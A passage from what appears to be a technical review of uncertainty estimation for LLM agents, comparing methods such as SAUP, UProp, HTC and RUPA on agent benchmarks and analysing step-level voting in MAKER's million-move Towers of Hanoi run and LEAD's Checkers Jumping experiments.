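Bouchard and Chauhan's results seem to contradict the idea of judging a run by its worst step. When they scored each run of gpt-4o-mini by its least probable action, adjusted for length, the AUROC was 0.72 on retail but 0.24 on telecom. The difference from TRACER is probably that their score used only token probabilities, while TRACER can also respond to repetition and mismatches. An improbable action may be a sensible response to an unusual problem, whereas repeating a question for the fifth time is a bad sign even if the model gave every word a high probability.

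Results for average token probabilities on telecom also differ between the studies. The probabilities were mildly useful for both models that Oh and colleagues tested, but close to chance or worse for all five in Bouchard and Chauhan's study. The studies used different models and simulated customers, and Bouchard and Chauhan had their agents write tool calls as plain text to make the token probabilities available. Success rates ranged from 11% to 97%, so the kinds of failure may also have differed between studies.

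### The shortage of labels for single steps

We could settle some of these questions if we knew which step went wrong in each failed run. We could then check whether a score was high at that step or only elsewhere in the run. τ²-bench gives one result per run, so even TRACER's success doesn't show that the steps it rates riskiest caused the failures.

Most other benchmarks have the same limitation. Oh and colleagues surveyed 44 of them and found that four judge every turn, ten check intermediate milestones, and 30 judge only the final result. Judging every turn is hard because runs can be more than a hundred steps long, and an annotator may need a couple of hours just to understand the rules of a task. Often there is also no single right action. The agent in the example could reasonably have asked about travel before airplane mode.

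A program like the planner in the household simulation might be able to label some of the steps in a telecom task automatically, because the benchmark already contains the actions that repair each fault. The program could check whether each change to the phone or the account removed or added a fault. Labeling the agent's questions would be much harder, because the value of a question depends on what the agent already knew and what the customer could answer.

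## Carrying uncertainty from step to step with SAUP and UProp

Most of the scores that researchers tried on τ²-bench rate each step separately and then combine the ratings. They can rate a step as certain even though it depends on a guess made in an earlier step. Several newer estimators are designed to carry the earlier uncertainty forward.

Suppose a user asks an agent to move "the March report" to an archive without giving the year. The folders `reports/2025` and `reports/2026` each contain a March report. The agent lists one folder, choosing each with probability 0.5. It then moves the report from that folder with probability 0.98 and the other report with probability 0.02.

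Given the history, the second command has an entropy of only 0.14 bits, so it looks almost certain. But before the run, the agent was equally likely to move either report, which is an entropy of 1 bit. The difference of 0.86 bits is *inherited uncertainty*. Listing a folder gave the agent no information about which year the user meant, so the original doubt remains even though the second command has low entropy.

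### How SAUP weights each step

SAUP stands for Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, designed it for agents that write a thought and an action at each step and then receive an observation. It gives more weight to steps at which the agent seems to have lost its way:

1. **Measure the uncertainty of the step, U_n.** This is the average surprisal of the tokens in the thought and the action. Other single-step scores can take its place.
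2. **Measure two distances.** D_a is the distance between the user's question and everything in the run so far, and it should grow if the agent drifts off topic. D_o is the distance between the agent's action and the observation that follows, and it should be large if a search returns something irrelevant. A small language model trained on question answering scores how well two texts match, and the inverse of that score is the distance.
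3. **Turn the distances into a weight, W_n.** The simple version adds them: W_n = D_a + D_o.
4. **Combine the N steps** with a root mean square, which gives large values more influence than an ordinary average does:

U_run = √[ (1/N) · Σ_n (W_n · U_n)² ]

A second version learns the weights with a *hidden Markov model*, which assumes that something unobserved changes from step to step and affects what we can measure. Here, that is the agent's situation, which is on track, moderately off track or far off track. People label the situation at each step of some example runs. The Baum–Welch algorithm, a standard procedure, then estimates how often agents move between the three situations and which distances are typical of each. In a new run, the model infers the situation from the distances.

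The paper doesn't state the numerical weight for each situation, so anyone implementing this version has to choose the weights. They also have to decide how to enter the two distances, because the paper's text describes them as separate inputs to the model, while its algorithm adds them together first.

### SAUP's results

Zhao and colleagues tested SAUP with two Llama 3 models and GPT-4o. The agents answered 2,000 HotpotQA questions, 229 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, and a sample from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They could search Wikipedia or Google. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the three models.

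| Score | HotpotQA | MMLU | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token surprisal, final step only | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| All steps, equal weights | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| More weight on later steps | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| SAUP, simple distances | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| SAUP, hidden Markov model | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.79 |

The peer-reviewed version, *Uncertainty Propagation on LLM Agent* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), claims improvements in AUROC of up to 20%. In the 2024 results, SAUP's largest gain over the best competing score was 0.19, for the smaller Llama model on StrategyQA. For GPT-4o on HotpotQA, the gain was less than 0.01, and an unweighted average did slightly better than SAUP.

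Using every step explains much of the improvement on HotpotQA and MMLU, while the distances matter most on StrategyQA. The hidden Markov model improves on the simple distances by only about 0.01 on average, and the simple distances need no labelled runs. Since labelling is the most laborious part of the method, the simple version looks like the better starting point. Zhao and colleagues didn't report how well the distances predict failure without the token probabilities, so it is unclear how much the uncertainty itself contributes on StrategyQA.

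SAUP multiplies each step's weight by its surprisal, so a step with almost no surprisal adds almost nothing to the score, however bad the situation is. SAUP would probably also miss the problem with the March report, because the agent finds a March report in whichever folder it lists, so the search looks relevant and both distances stay small.

### Inherited uncertainty in UProp

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, tried to measure inherited uncertainty directly. They call it *extrinsic*, and call the uncertainty that remains once the history is fixed *intrinsic*. For the two commands in the example, Y₁ and Y₂, the relation is

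H(Y₂) = H(Y₂ | Y₁) + I(Y₁; Y₂)

or 1 = 0.14 + 0.86 bits. I is the *mutual information*, or expected information gain, between the two decisions:

I(Y₁; Y₂) = Σ p(y₁, y₂) · log₂ [ p(y₂ | y₁) / p(y₂) ]

The logarithm for a single pair of decisions is its *pointwise mutual information*. Listing the 2025 folder and then moving the 2025 report has a value of log₂(0.98 / 0.5) = 0.97 bits. Listing the 2025 folder and then moving the 2026 report has a value of log₂(0.02 / 0.5) = −4.64 bits. Weighted by how often each kind of pair occurs, the average is

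0.98 × 0.97 + 0.02 × (−4.64) = 0.86

UProp holds the earlier decision fixed and averages over the later ones. Duan and colleagues call this average pointwise mutual information too.

In a longer run, step t can inherit uncertainty from every earlier decision. With x as the user's instruction, its total uncertainty is

H(y_t | x) = H(y_t | y₁, …, y_{t−1}, x) + Σ_{i<t} I(y_t; y_i | y_{i+1}, …, y_{t−1}, x)

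The first term is easy to estimate by asking the model several times for its next decision. The mutual information is much harder to estimate because it depends on what the agent would have done after every other possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps.

### Sampling alternative runs

UProp examines a limited number of histories:

1. At each step, sample N possible decisions from the model.
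2. Pick one at random, carry it out and record the observation.
3. Repeat until the agent gives its final answer.
4. Do the whole run Z times, and average the scores.

Duan and colleagues set both N and Z to 10, so a five-step task requires 500 sampled decisions and 50 executed ones, compared with five of each in an ordinary run. Every run needs its own copy of the environment. The method also assumes that the same decisions always lead to the same observations, so it doesn't account for uncertainty in how tools and users respond.

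The samples still don't reveal what the agent would have done after the decisions it didn't carry out. UProp fills this gap with a *local smoothness* assumption, that similar decisions lead to similar probabilities for the next decision. It then estimates the uncertainty that step t inherits from step i as

−log Σ_n K(d(y_i⁽ⁿ⁾, y_i⁽ᵏ⁾))

Here y_i⁽ᵏ⁾ is the decision the agent carried out, y_i⁽ⁿ⁾ is one of the sampled decisions, and d is the difference between them as text strings. K is a bell-shaped curve that gives less weight to samples that differ more. If the samples at an earlier step were nearly identical, that step should add little uncertainty to later ones.

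The later decision, y_t, cancels out in the derivation of this formula, so the estimate measures only how varied the samples were at the earlier step. Suppose the agent with the March report would ask the user for the year after listing either folder. Its second action would be the same in both cases and would inherit no uncertainty from the first, but UProp's estimate would not change.

The example also violates the smoothness assumption. One of `ls reports/2025` and `ls reports/2026` leads to the wrong report, but the commands differ by only one character, so UProp would treat them as nearly the same decision and estimate little inherited uncertainty.

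### The convergence results

Duan and colleagues prove that the average over sampled runs converges to the total uncertainty of the run as Z grows. They also prove that, if local smoothness holds, the estimate of the inherited part converges to its true value as N grows.

Both proofs have problems. The average in the first proof converges to the sum of each step's total uncertainty, which is 1 + 1 = 2 bits for the March report. The paper equates this sum with the entropy of the whole run, but the entropy is only 1 + 0.14 = 1.14 bits, because the sum counts the doubt about the year twice. The two quantities are equal only when no decision depends on an earlier one.

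The curve K in the second proof lacks the necessary scaling. With the printed formula and N = 10, identical samples give an inherited uncertainty of about 7 instead of zero, and this value grows without limit as N increases. An implementation should at least rescale K so that identical samples give zero.

A further difficulty comes from the correction for run length. Step t can inherit from t − 1 earlier decisions, so the raw total grows faster than the number of steps. UProp therefore divides it:

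score = Σ_t (intrinsic_t + inherited_t) / Σ_t (1 + inherited_t / intrinsic_t)

With the exact values for the March report, this gives 2 / 8.07 = 0.25 bits. If the second command had the same intrinsic uncertainty but inherited none, the score would be 1.14 / 2 = 0.57 bits. So inherited uncertainty *lowers* the score in the case UProp was meant to catch. This happens because the formula is a weighted average of the intrinsic uncertainties, and inheritance adds weight to the step that inherits. If that step's intrinsic uncertainty is below the run's average, the added weight lowers the score. Unless the researchers' code differs from the published formula, UProp's results may have a different cause from the one proposed in the theory.

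### UProp's results

The main tests used StrategyQA and the operating-system part of AgentBench, where an agent answers questions about a Linux computer or changes its settings by typing commands. The tests covered five models, including GPT-4.1 Nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. As baselines, Duan and colleagues used seven scores designed for single answers. They calculated each score at every step of the same sampled runs and then averaged the results.

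| Benchmark | UProp, average AUROC | Predictive entropy, the best baseline | Range of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench, operating system | 0.771 | 0.748 | 0.679–0.741 |
| StrategyQA | 0.628 | 0.593 | 0.518–0.585 |

UProp beat every baseline in eight of the ten combinations of model and benchmark, though by only 0.002 in two of those eight. The gains were largest for Gemma 2 27B. The AgentBench set has 144 tasks and StrategyQA has 200, so many of the differences could be due to chance. The tables give no confidence intervals.

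UProp's average AUROC on AgentBench was 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the most natural alternative, which simply averages predictive entropy over the steps. This gain of 0.023 is less than half the gain suggested by removing the inherited part from UProp, which lowered its AUROC by 0.053, to 0.718.

Duan and colleagues also found that inherited uncertainty makes up most of the total after the first few steps. This is weak evidence that uncertainty actually builds up, because the formula adds another inherited term for each earlier decision.

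### Holistic Trajectory Calibration

SAUP and UProp start from a theory of how uncertainty spreads, and neither produces a probability of success. *Holistic Trajectory Calibration*, or HTC, learns one from past runs. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, summarise a run in 48 numbers, nearly all of them calculated from its token probabilities. Some describe how confidence changes between steps, and others how much it varies within a step, how the first and last steps look, or how long the run is. A logistic model turns them into a probability:

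P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where x is the list of 48 numbers, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. One version keeps all the features but discourages large weights. Another, HTC-Reduced, sets many weights to zero. Such a simple model suits the small amount of data available, and in a test with 100 to 400 runs it was more accurate and more consistent than neural networks.

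The table shows three of the eight benchmarks. SimpleQA tests factual knowledge, GPQA consists of difficult science questions, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is harder still. Temperature scaling is a standard correction with one adjustable number.

| | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, last step's token probability with temperature scaling | 0.071 | 0.139 | 0.436 |
| ECE, HTC-Reduced | 0.068 | 0.102 | 0.031 |
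| AUROC, best token-probability baseline | 0.699 | 0.649 | 0.628 |
| AUROC, HTC-Reduced | 0.752 | 0.706 | 0.644 |

The very large improvement in ECE on HLE is less impressive than it looks because temperature scaling can't fit a test on which the agent usually fails. It can pull a high forecast down towards 50% but not below. HTC can learn a low success rate through its constant b, but its AUROC rose by only 0.016, so it was hardly better at telling which answers were right. The AUROC gains of over 0.05 on the other two benchmarks are more meaningful.

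Zhang and colleagues also trained one calibrator on several benchmarks and applied it to GAIA without further training. It had the lowest ECE of the methods they compared on GAIA, which is useful for organisations with few labelled runs of their own.

### Graphs of dependent steps

Treating a run as a simple sequence can hide which steps depend on which. In *RUPA*, short for Relational Uncertainty Propagation for Agents, a program turns the run into a graph. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, link each step to recent ones that it repeats, continues or responds to. The program finds these links from similarity in meaning and from cue words such as "therefore", "instead" and "timeout". Repetition and error messages carry the most uncertainty forward, and links lose strength with age. Each step's risk is

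R_t = U_t + H_t

where U_t is the uncertainty of the current step and H_t is a weighted average of the risks of earlier steps, plus a penalty for drifting away from the original task.

Ma and colleagues compared RUPA with other estimators on τ²-bench, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GAIA. These are the averages over six open models:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.64 |
| Sequence probability | 0.64 |
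| UProp | 0.66 |
| SAUP | 0.67 |
| TRACER | 0.67 |
| RUPA | 0.71 |

RUPA had the highest AUROC in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark. In one of the 14, GPT-OSS-120B on Terminal-Bench, its leading score was 0.500, which is no better than chance. SAUP and UProp did only slightly better than entropy, but the comparison may be unfair to them. Neither had official code, so Ma and colleagues wrote their own versions. They also limited methods that rely on repeated sampling to three samples, whereas the UProp paper's tests used ten runs with ten samples at each step.

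The links themselves appear to help. Replacing RUPA's graph with a random one lowered its AUROC from 0.718 to 0.681 with one model, MiniMax-M2.7.

The formula for errors that pass between agents is simpler. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, studied systems in which several agents work on one problem and read each other's messages. An agent's output can be wrong because it makes its own mistake or because it accepts someone else's:

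r = 1 − (1 − u) · Π_p (1 − α_p · r_p)

Here u is the probability that the agent makes its own mistake, r_p is the probability that message p is wrong, and α_p is the probability that the agent accepts message p if it is wrong. The agents report α_p themselves. In a single chain where every agent accepts every message, r is one minus the prefix product.

In one case, the question was how many hours each of four painters worked if they painted for 3/8 of a day, every day, for three weeks. The answer is 189. Two agents wrongly divided this by four and got 47.25, while a third got it right. A fourth agent, the summariser, sided with the majority and put its own chance of error at 10%. It reported 90% acceptance for each wrong answer and 30% for the right one. The three agents' uncertainties were 0.20, 0.30 and 0.05, so

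r = 1 − 0.90 × (1 − 0.18) × (1 − 0.27) × (1 − 0.015) = 0.469

The propagated figure is a much better warning than 10%, but its calculation treats the two wrong agents' errors as independent, although they made the same mistake. If their errors always occurred together, the formula should count only the larger one, and r would be 0.35.

Liu and colleagues tested the method with models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on maths, medical and coding questions. It improved the AUROC for final answers in most settings, by a median of 7.3% relative to the agent's own confidence score. Setting every α_p to 1 lowered the AUROC by only about 0.01 on average, so most of the gain came from including the other agents' uncertainty rather than from the values of α_p. The self-reported α_p did still predict whether agents would copy an error. When the message was wrong, they copied the error 5% of the time in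 the lowest band of reported acceptance and 97% of the time in the highest.

### Run length as a confounder

Failed runs are often longer, so an estimator can seem to measure accumulated uncertainty when its score only reflects the number of steps. Lin and colleagues found that agents' own confidence estimates did not consistently outperform a step count, and in Bouchard and Chauhan's tests the number of turns had an average AUROC of 0.66 on τ²-bench. In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, SAUP averaged 0.66 on that benchmark, UProp 0.70 and RUPA 0.71. The two studies used different models, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they are close enough that the comparison should have included a step count as a baseline.

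The main comparisons for SAUP, UProp, HTC and RUPA don't include one. HTC uses the number of steps as a feature, so some of its advantage over token probabilities could come from that. RUPA's risk can also rise simply because a run continues, since each step adds its own uncertainty to an average of earlier risks. SAUP and UProp both divide by something that grows with the run, but their scores could still be related to its length. For example, SAUP's D_a compares the question with a history that grows with each step.

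Some evidence indicates that the gains are not all due to length. Ma and colleagues also scored runs after a fixed number of steps, which largely removes differences in length, and RUPA still did better than the other estimators. The evidence is stronger for PropUQ-MAS. In its main tests every system had four agents, so a step counter would have given all runs of the same system the same score. But those runs are very short, so the result may not hold for an agent that works for 50 steps.

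A direct test would be to calculate the AUROC separately for runs with the same number of steps, or to check whether a score improves predictions that already use the step count. The researchers could do either with runs they have already collected.

### Scores during a run

A score computed after the last step can help someone decide whether to trust an answer, but it comes too late to stop the agent from running a harmful command.

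| Estimator | Full runs per task | Training data | Score during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAUP, simple distances | 1 | None | Possible in principle |
| SAUP, hidden Markov model | 1 | Runs with a label for every step | Not as published |
| UProp | 10 | None | Not as tested |
| HTC | 1 | Runs labelled as successes or failures | Proposed, but not in the main tests |
| RUPA | 1 | Unlabelled runs | Yes |
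| PropUQ-MAS | 1 | None | Yes |

SAUP's published algorithm calculates the learned weights only after the last step. A hidden Markov model can also estimate the current state from the observations so far, so a version of SAUP that gives warnings during the run should be possible. Someone would have to test how much accuracy it loses. HTC would need similar work, because some of its features describe the last step of a finished run.

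UProp's default score for an answer uses only the sampled runs that end with that answer, so it can't be computed until those runs finish. An organisation could do all the sampling in copies of the environment before the agent acts in the real one, but this is practical only if the copies are easy to make and behave like the original.

### Several valid actions

Even a perfect measure of inherited uncertainty could raise false alarms. One HotpotQA question asks which country both the cartoon *House of Cosbys* and Bill Cosby come from. If an agent chooses at random which to look up first and then looks up the other, the first action has 1 bit of uncertainty and the second inherits 1 bit from it. These figures are almost the same as those for the March report, even though both orders lead to the same answer.

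Every estimator here that uses token probabilities has this problem to some degree, because a model with several good options spreads its probability over them. UProp adds to the problem by comparing decisions as strings. `grep -c error log.txt` and `awk '/error/' log.txt | wc -l` both count the lines that contain "error", but they share little text, so UProp would treat them as very different decisions. Duan and colleagues chose string comparison because agents' actions are usually short and a model that compares meanings would take a lot of compute to run at every step. String comparison may work for a search agent with two or three types of action, but it is riskier for an agent that writes its own commands.

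None of these studies reports how often a high score came from a step with several good actions. Measuring this would require people to judge the alternative actions at individual steps, and most agent benchmarks lack such labels.

Comparing outcomes avoids much of the problem. All runs of the *House of Cosbys* question should give the same country, while runs with the March report would leave different files in the archive. UProp already produces ten complete runs per task, so counting how many reach the same outcome would take almost no extra computation. Duan and colleagues didn't include this count among their baselines, which all score individual steps.

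## Checking every step by vote in a million-step puzzle

Comparing complete runs shows which result is most common, but only after every run has finished. An agent can instead take a vote among several answers at each step and carry out only the winner, which keeps most mistakes out of the history. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* to make more than a million moves in a puzzle without a mistake.

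The puzzle is the Towers of Hanoi. A stack of disks of different sizes sits on one of three pegs, and the player must move the stack to another peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would still make about 1,050 mistakes on average. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), by Cognizant, whose lab led the work, cites an Apple study in which leading reasoning models failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves.

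### One move per call

The researchers' system, MAKER, repeats the same procedure for every move:

1. A program writes a fresh prompt containing the rules, the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and nothing else from the run.
2. The model replies with the next move and the position that results from it.
3. The program discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and asks again.
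4. Each remaining reply is one vote. Voting continues until one answer has three more votes than any other.
5. The winning move and position go into the next prompt.

The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it.

A long reply suggests an error because each call requires so little work. Replies of up to about 700 tokens were wrong roughly once in a thousand, and longer ones about once in ten. In one reply at move 539,011, the model treated a disk as free to move although another lay on top of it. It therefore counted three legal moves instead of the one expected under the strategy, and went over the same options until it reached a limit of 2,048 tokens.

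The format check also tests some of the content. It rejects any position in which the 20 disks don't each appear exactly once.

### The voting rule

Suppose each vote is right with probability p, the votes are independent, and all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k. If it contains j wrong votes, it contains j + k right ones, and its probability is

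p^(j+k) · (1 − p)^j

Now reverse every vote. The wrong answer wins by k, and the probability of this sequence is

p^j · (1 − p)^(j+k)

The original sequence is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as its reverse, whatever j is. Since every winning sequence has such a partner, the odds in favour of the right answer are p^k to (1 − p)^k, and

P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

With p = 0.85 and k = 2, this gives the 0.97 from the tiger problem, where the agent waited until it had heard two more sounds from one side than from the other.

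The probability of making s moves without a mistake is this figure raised to the power s. The table uses this formula for 20 disks and 99% accuracy per vote.

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move | Expected wrong moves | Chance of a flawless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.1 | 34% |
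| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Requiring a lead of three votes takes 3.1 votes per move on average, and requiring a lead of four takes 4.1. If the votes are independent, a run that would probably fail with a lead of three will almost certainly succeed with one extra vote per move.

### Models, error rates and cost

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated each model's error rate on randomly chosen moves. They could do this because the strategy determines the correct move at every step. The error rates stayed stable as they added disks, and some small models that don't reason before answering did about as well as reasoning models.

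The expected cost of a run is approximately

cost ≈ c · s · k / (v · (2p − 1))

where c is the price of one reply and v is the share of replies that pass the filter. Among the commercial models they considered, gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token and o3-mini made the fewest errors, but gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest expected cost. Even a flawless model would have cost more if its replies were expensive, because it would still have to make every move. The open model gpt-oss-20B was cheaper still, but the researchers found its provider's service less reliable and chose gpt-4.1-mini. By their estimate, this saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models.

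The researchers aimed for a 95% chance of a flawless run and calculated that a lead of three votes would be enough. By the formula, a lead of three gives that chance only if the error rate per vote is below about 0.36%. In the full run, every move was correct. The first three votes on each move accounted for most of the cost, and the number of undecided moves fell exponentially after that.

Longer tasks need few extra votes per step. At 99% accuracy, raising the required lead by one vote allows a task about 99 times as long at the same reliability. The necessary lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, and the total cost grows with s · ln s.

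The cost depends much more on how many moves each call has to produce. At 99% accuracy per move, the expected cost would roughly double with 100 moves per call and would be about 17,000 times as high with 1,000. Two replies support the same answer only if all their moves match, and a reply of 1,000 moves would be entirely right about once in 23,000 attempts.

### A move that took 18 votes

To check whether votes tend to fail on the same moves, Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random moves. It was never wrong twice on the same move. This was encouraging, but the sample covered less than 1% of the puzzle's moves, so the full puzzle could still contain about 300 double errors.

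Some moves in the full run were harder than others. If every move had been equally hard, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. The actual number was much higher when the program accepted long replies and tried to repair badly formatted ones, and it fell when the program discarded both kinds. This drop was the main benefit of discarding them, since long replies were too rare to affect the average error rate much.

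Move 10,241 needed 18 votes, far more than any other. The right move was to take disk 2 from the third peg to the second. In some replies, the model read the list of disks on the third peg from the wrong end, so it treated disk 14 as the top disk and moved disk 13 onto that peg. These replies gave the new position in two different ways, so their votes were split between two answers. If MAKER had compared only the moves, these wrong votes would have counted together, and the result might have been closer. When the researchers drew more samples, the right answer's lead kept growing.

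### What the puzzle provides

Each prompt in MAKER gave the model the strategy and the complete position, and every move had one right answer, so the model had nothing to discover. The result is therefore about carrying out a plan, and Cognizant describes applying the method to planning and creative work as the next step. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle, and say they chose it to test reliability over many steps.

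In a preliminary experiment with multiplication, the agents also did the planning. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, and others voted on the proposals and on the answers. With enough votes, the system solved all of its problems with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. A multiplication problem still has a single right answer and contains all the information needed to find it.

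### Hard steps in Checkers Jumping

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested the same approach on a much shorter puzzle, and it often failed. Checkers Jumping starts with n red and n blue pieces at opposite ends of a row, with one empty cell between them. The two colours must swap sides by sliding into the empty cell or jumping over a piece of the other colour. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 with 13 pieces per side. As with MAKER, each call received the strategy and the current position and made one move.

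The researchers sampled 50 replies for every position. The error rate was close to zero on most moves, but on a few *hard steps* o4-mini was wrong more than half the time once n reached 12, and so was GPT-5.2 at n = 15. On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate never went above 8% on any move.

Voting makes a hard step worse. If the right answer has a probability of 40% and a single wrong answer has the other 60%, the formula gives:

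| Lead required | Chance that the right answer wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 4 | 16% |

One such step is enough to spoil a run. Suppose a model is 99.9% accurate on 194 moves and 40% accurate on one. It completes the puzzle 33% of the time without voting, but only 16% of the time when each move requires a lead of four votes. Its average accuracy is 99.6%, from which the formula would predict almost no failures.

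Voting can still pick the right answer when accuracy is below 50%. If a model is right 40% of the time and the other 60% is spread over many different wrong answers, the right one can still get the most votes. Voting goes wrong when one particular wrong answer is more likely than the right one. In Checkers Jumping, the wrong answers were often alike. When a red piece joined a long row of red pieces, o4-mini tended to leave one out, so the new board was one piece short. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue piece.

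A program that counted the pieces would reject all of these boards. MAKER's format check does the equivalent for disks, but Pushkin and Abbé tested voting without such a filter. They doubt that one would catch errors the model makes consistently, though it would almost certainly catch this one. Their results therefore show the limits of voting more clearly than the limits of MAKER as a whole.

### Looking several moves ahead

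A call that makes one move in isolation also can't repair an earlier mistake. If a board with a missing piece wins the vote, the next prompt contains only that board and no evidence of how it came about. Pushkin and Abbé call this the *no-recovery bottleneck*. Their remedy, LEAD (Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition), gives the model slightly more context when a move seems doubtful:

1. The model makes the next move n times, each time in a separate call. If all the answers agree, the program accepts the move.
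2. If they differ, the model writes out eight moves in a row, starting from the current position in some replies and from the previous position in others.
3. The program discards replies that contradict the move it has already accepted.
4. Each remaining reply votes for its version of the current move, and voting continues until one answer leads by three.

This works because a move can be hard at the start of a reply and easy in the middle of one. On its hardest move at n = 15, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started from that position. When it started one move earlier, it got each of the two moves right 74% of the time. If the same replies got both moves right, discarding those that got the earlier move wrong would leave only right answers. When the model started two moves earlier, it was always right. A correct beginning makes a correct continuation more likely, which is the opposite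 of self-conditioning on errors.

The table shows the percentage of runs that solved the puzzle, out of 50 for each entry.

| Model and pieces per side | One reply per move | Voting, lead of three | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 11 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini, 12 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini, 13 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2, 13 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2, 14 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2, 15 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
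| GPT-5.2, 16 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2, 17 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Qwen3-235B, 14 | 0 | 100 | 84 |
| Qwen3-235B, 15 | 0 | 94 | 96 |
| Qwen3-235B, 16 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 14 pieces per side but only a fifth of those with 13, even though the smaller ones take fewer moves. Length matters less here than whether the puzzle includes a move the model usually gets wrong.

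LEAD did worse than plain voting in one case, Qwen3-235B with 14 pieces. Its weakness is that it assumes a unanimous answer is right. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, 17 replies will all agree on it 42% of the time. On the largest GPT-5.2 and Qwen puzzles, LEAD's success rate would have been close to zero with the usual number of replies, so the researchers raised the number to 70, drawn from a fixed pool. The scores of 80% and 60% therefore depend on that adjustment.

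LEAD also uses many more tokens than voting. For o4-mini with 13 pieces, an average run used about 460,000 tokens with one reply per move, 1.5 million with voting and 7 million with LEAD. For GPT-5.2 with 17 pieces, LEAD used 43.5 million tokens, 21 times as many as voting.

Some of its parts contribute more than others. For o4-mini with 13 pieces, the success rate fell from 76% to 52% when the program kept contradictory replies, to 28% when replies stopped at the current move, and to zero when all replies started from the current position. Hard steps seem to require some recent context.

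Too much context causes the errors that MAKER avoids, and too little leaves the model with nothing to check an answer against. The best amount depends on the model. GPT-5.2 did better on large boards when it could make any number of moves per call than when it made one at a time, while the other models generally did better with one.

### Errors that voters share

Pushkin and Abbé found that different models mostly struggle with different steps, which suggests that a mixed group of voters would do better, though they did not test this. Evidence from other tasks is less encouraging. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes how agents with similar training or prompts can reach the same wrong answer through similar reasoning.

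*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models this with a shared failure that raises every voter's error rate at once. Suppose voters are normally wrong 5% of the time, but in 2% of cases a shared failure raises their error rate to 60%. Overall, a single voter is wrong 6.1% of the time and a majority of nine is wrong 1.5% of the time. With very many voters, the majority's error rate rises to 2%, because the majority is wrong in every case of shared failure.

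Real models may share many more errors than that. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measured how strongly errors correlate between open models from different families. If each voter is wrong 20% of the time, most of the measured correlations would still leave the group wrong between 4% and 18% of the time, however many voters took part. This calculation assumes that all voters are equally accurate and equally correlated, so it is only a rough guide to any real group.

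### Votes and checks in open-ended work

An agent that browses the web or writes commands rarely has a single right next action, and a vote can split between two commands that do the same thing. Agreement may also be weak evidence that an action is right, since gpt-4o-mini rarely changed its choice of action in Bouchard and Chauhan's airline conversations but usually failed.

*Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) applies step-level voting to web browsing. The agent samples several candidate actions at each step. The paper reports that the spread of votes predicts when further effort to choose between them will help, so its method, CATTS, spends extra computation only on steps where the votes are split, much as LEAD does.

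Voting over whole runs has brought little improvement. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but left around 40% of the questions unanswered.

Another approach is to have a model score each step. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) tests a model that rates how much progress a coding agent has made so far. Over 500 runs from Terminal-Bench, the ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.966 with the step number, which the developers take as evidence that the ratings measure progress well. But a step counter would score 1, so a high correlation doesn't show whether the ratings would fall after a bad step, such as deleting the wrong file.

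*VReAct* (2026) adds a separate layer of checks around an agent. In its pilot, every run with the checks ended in an accepted answer or a reasoned refusal to give one, whereas no run without them ended with the agent deciding to stop. The pilot covered only five questions and 47 runs with one small model, and it could not separate the effect of the checks from that of other safeguards added at the same time.

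## Using uncertainty during a run to check, ask or stop

Voting on every move generates extra answers even where the first one was almost certainly right. An agent could avoid much of that extra work if it could identify the doubtful steps. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called AUQ that states its confidence at every step and reconsiders an action only when that confidence is low.

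### Doubts kept in the history

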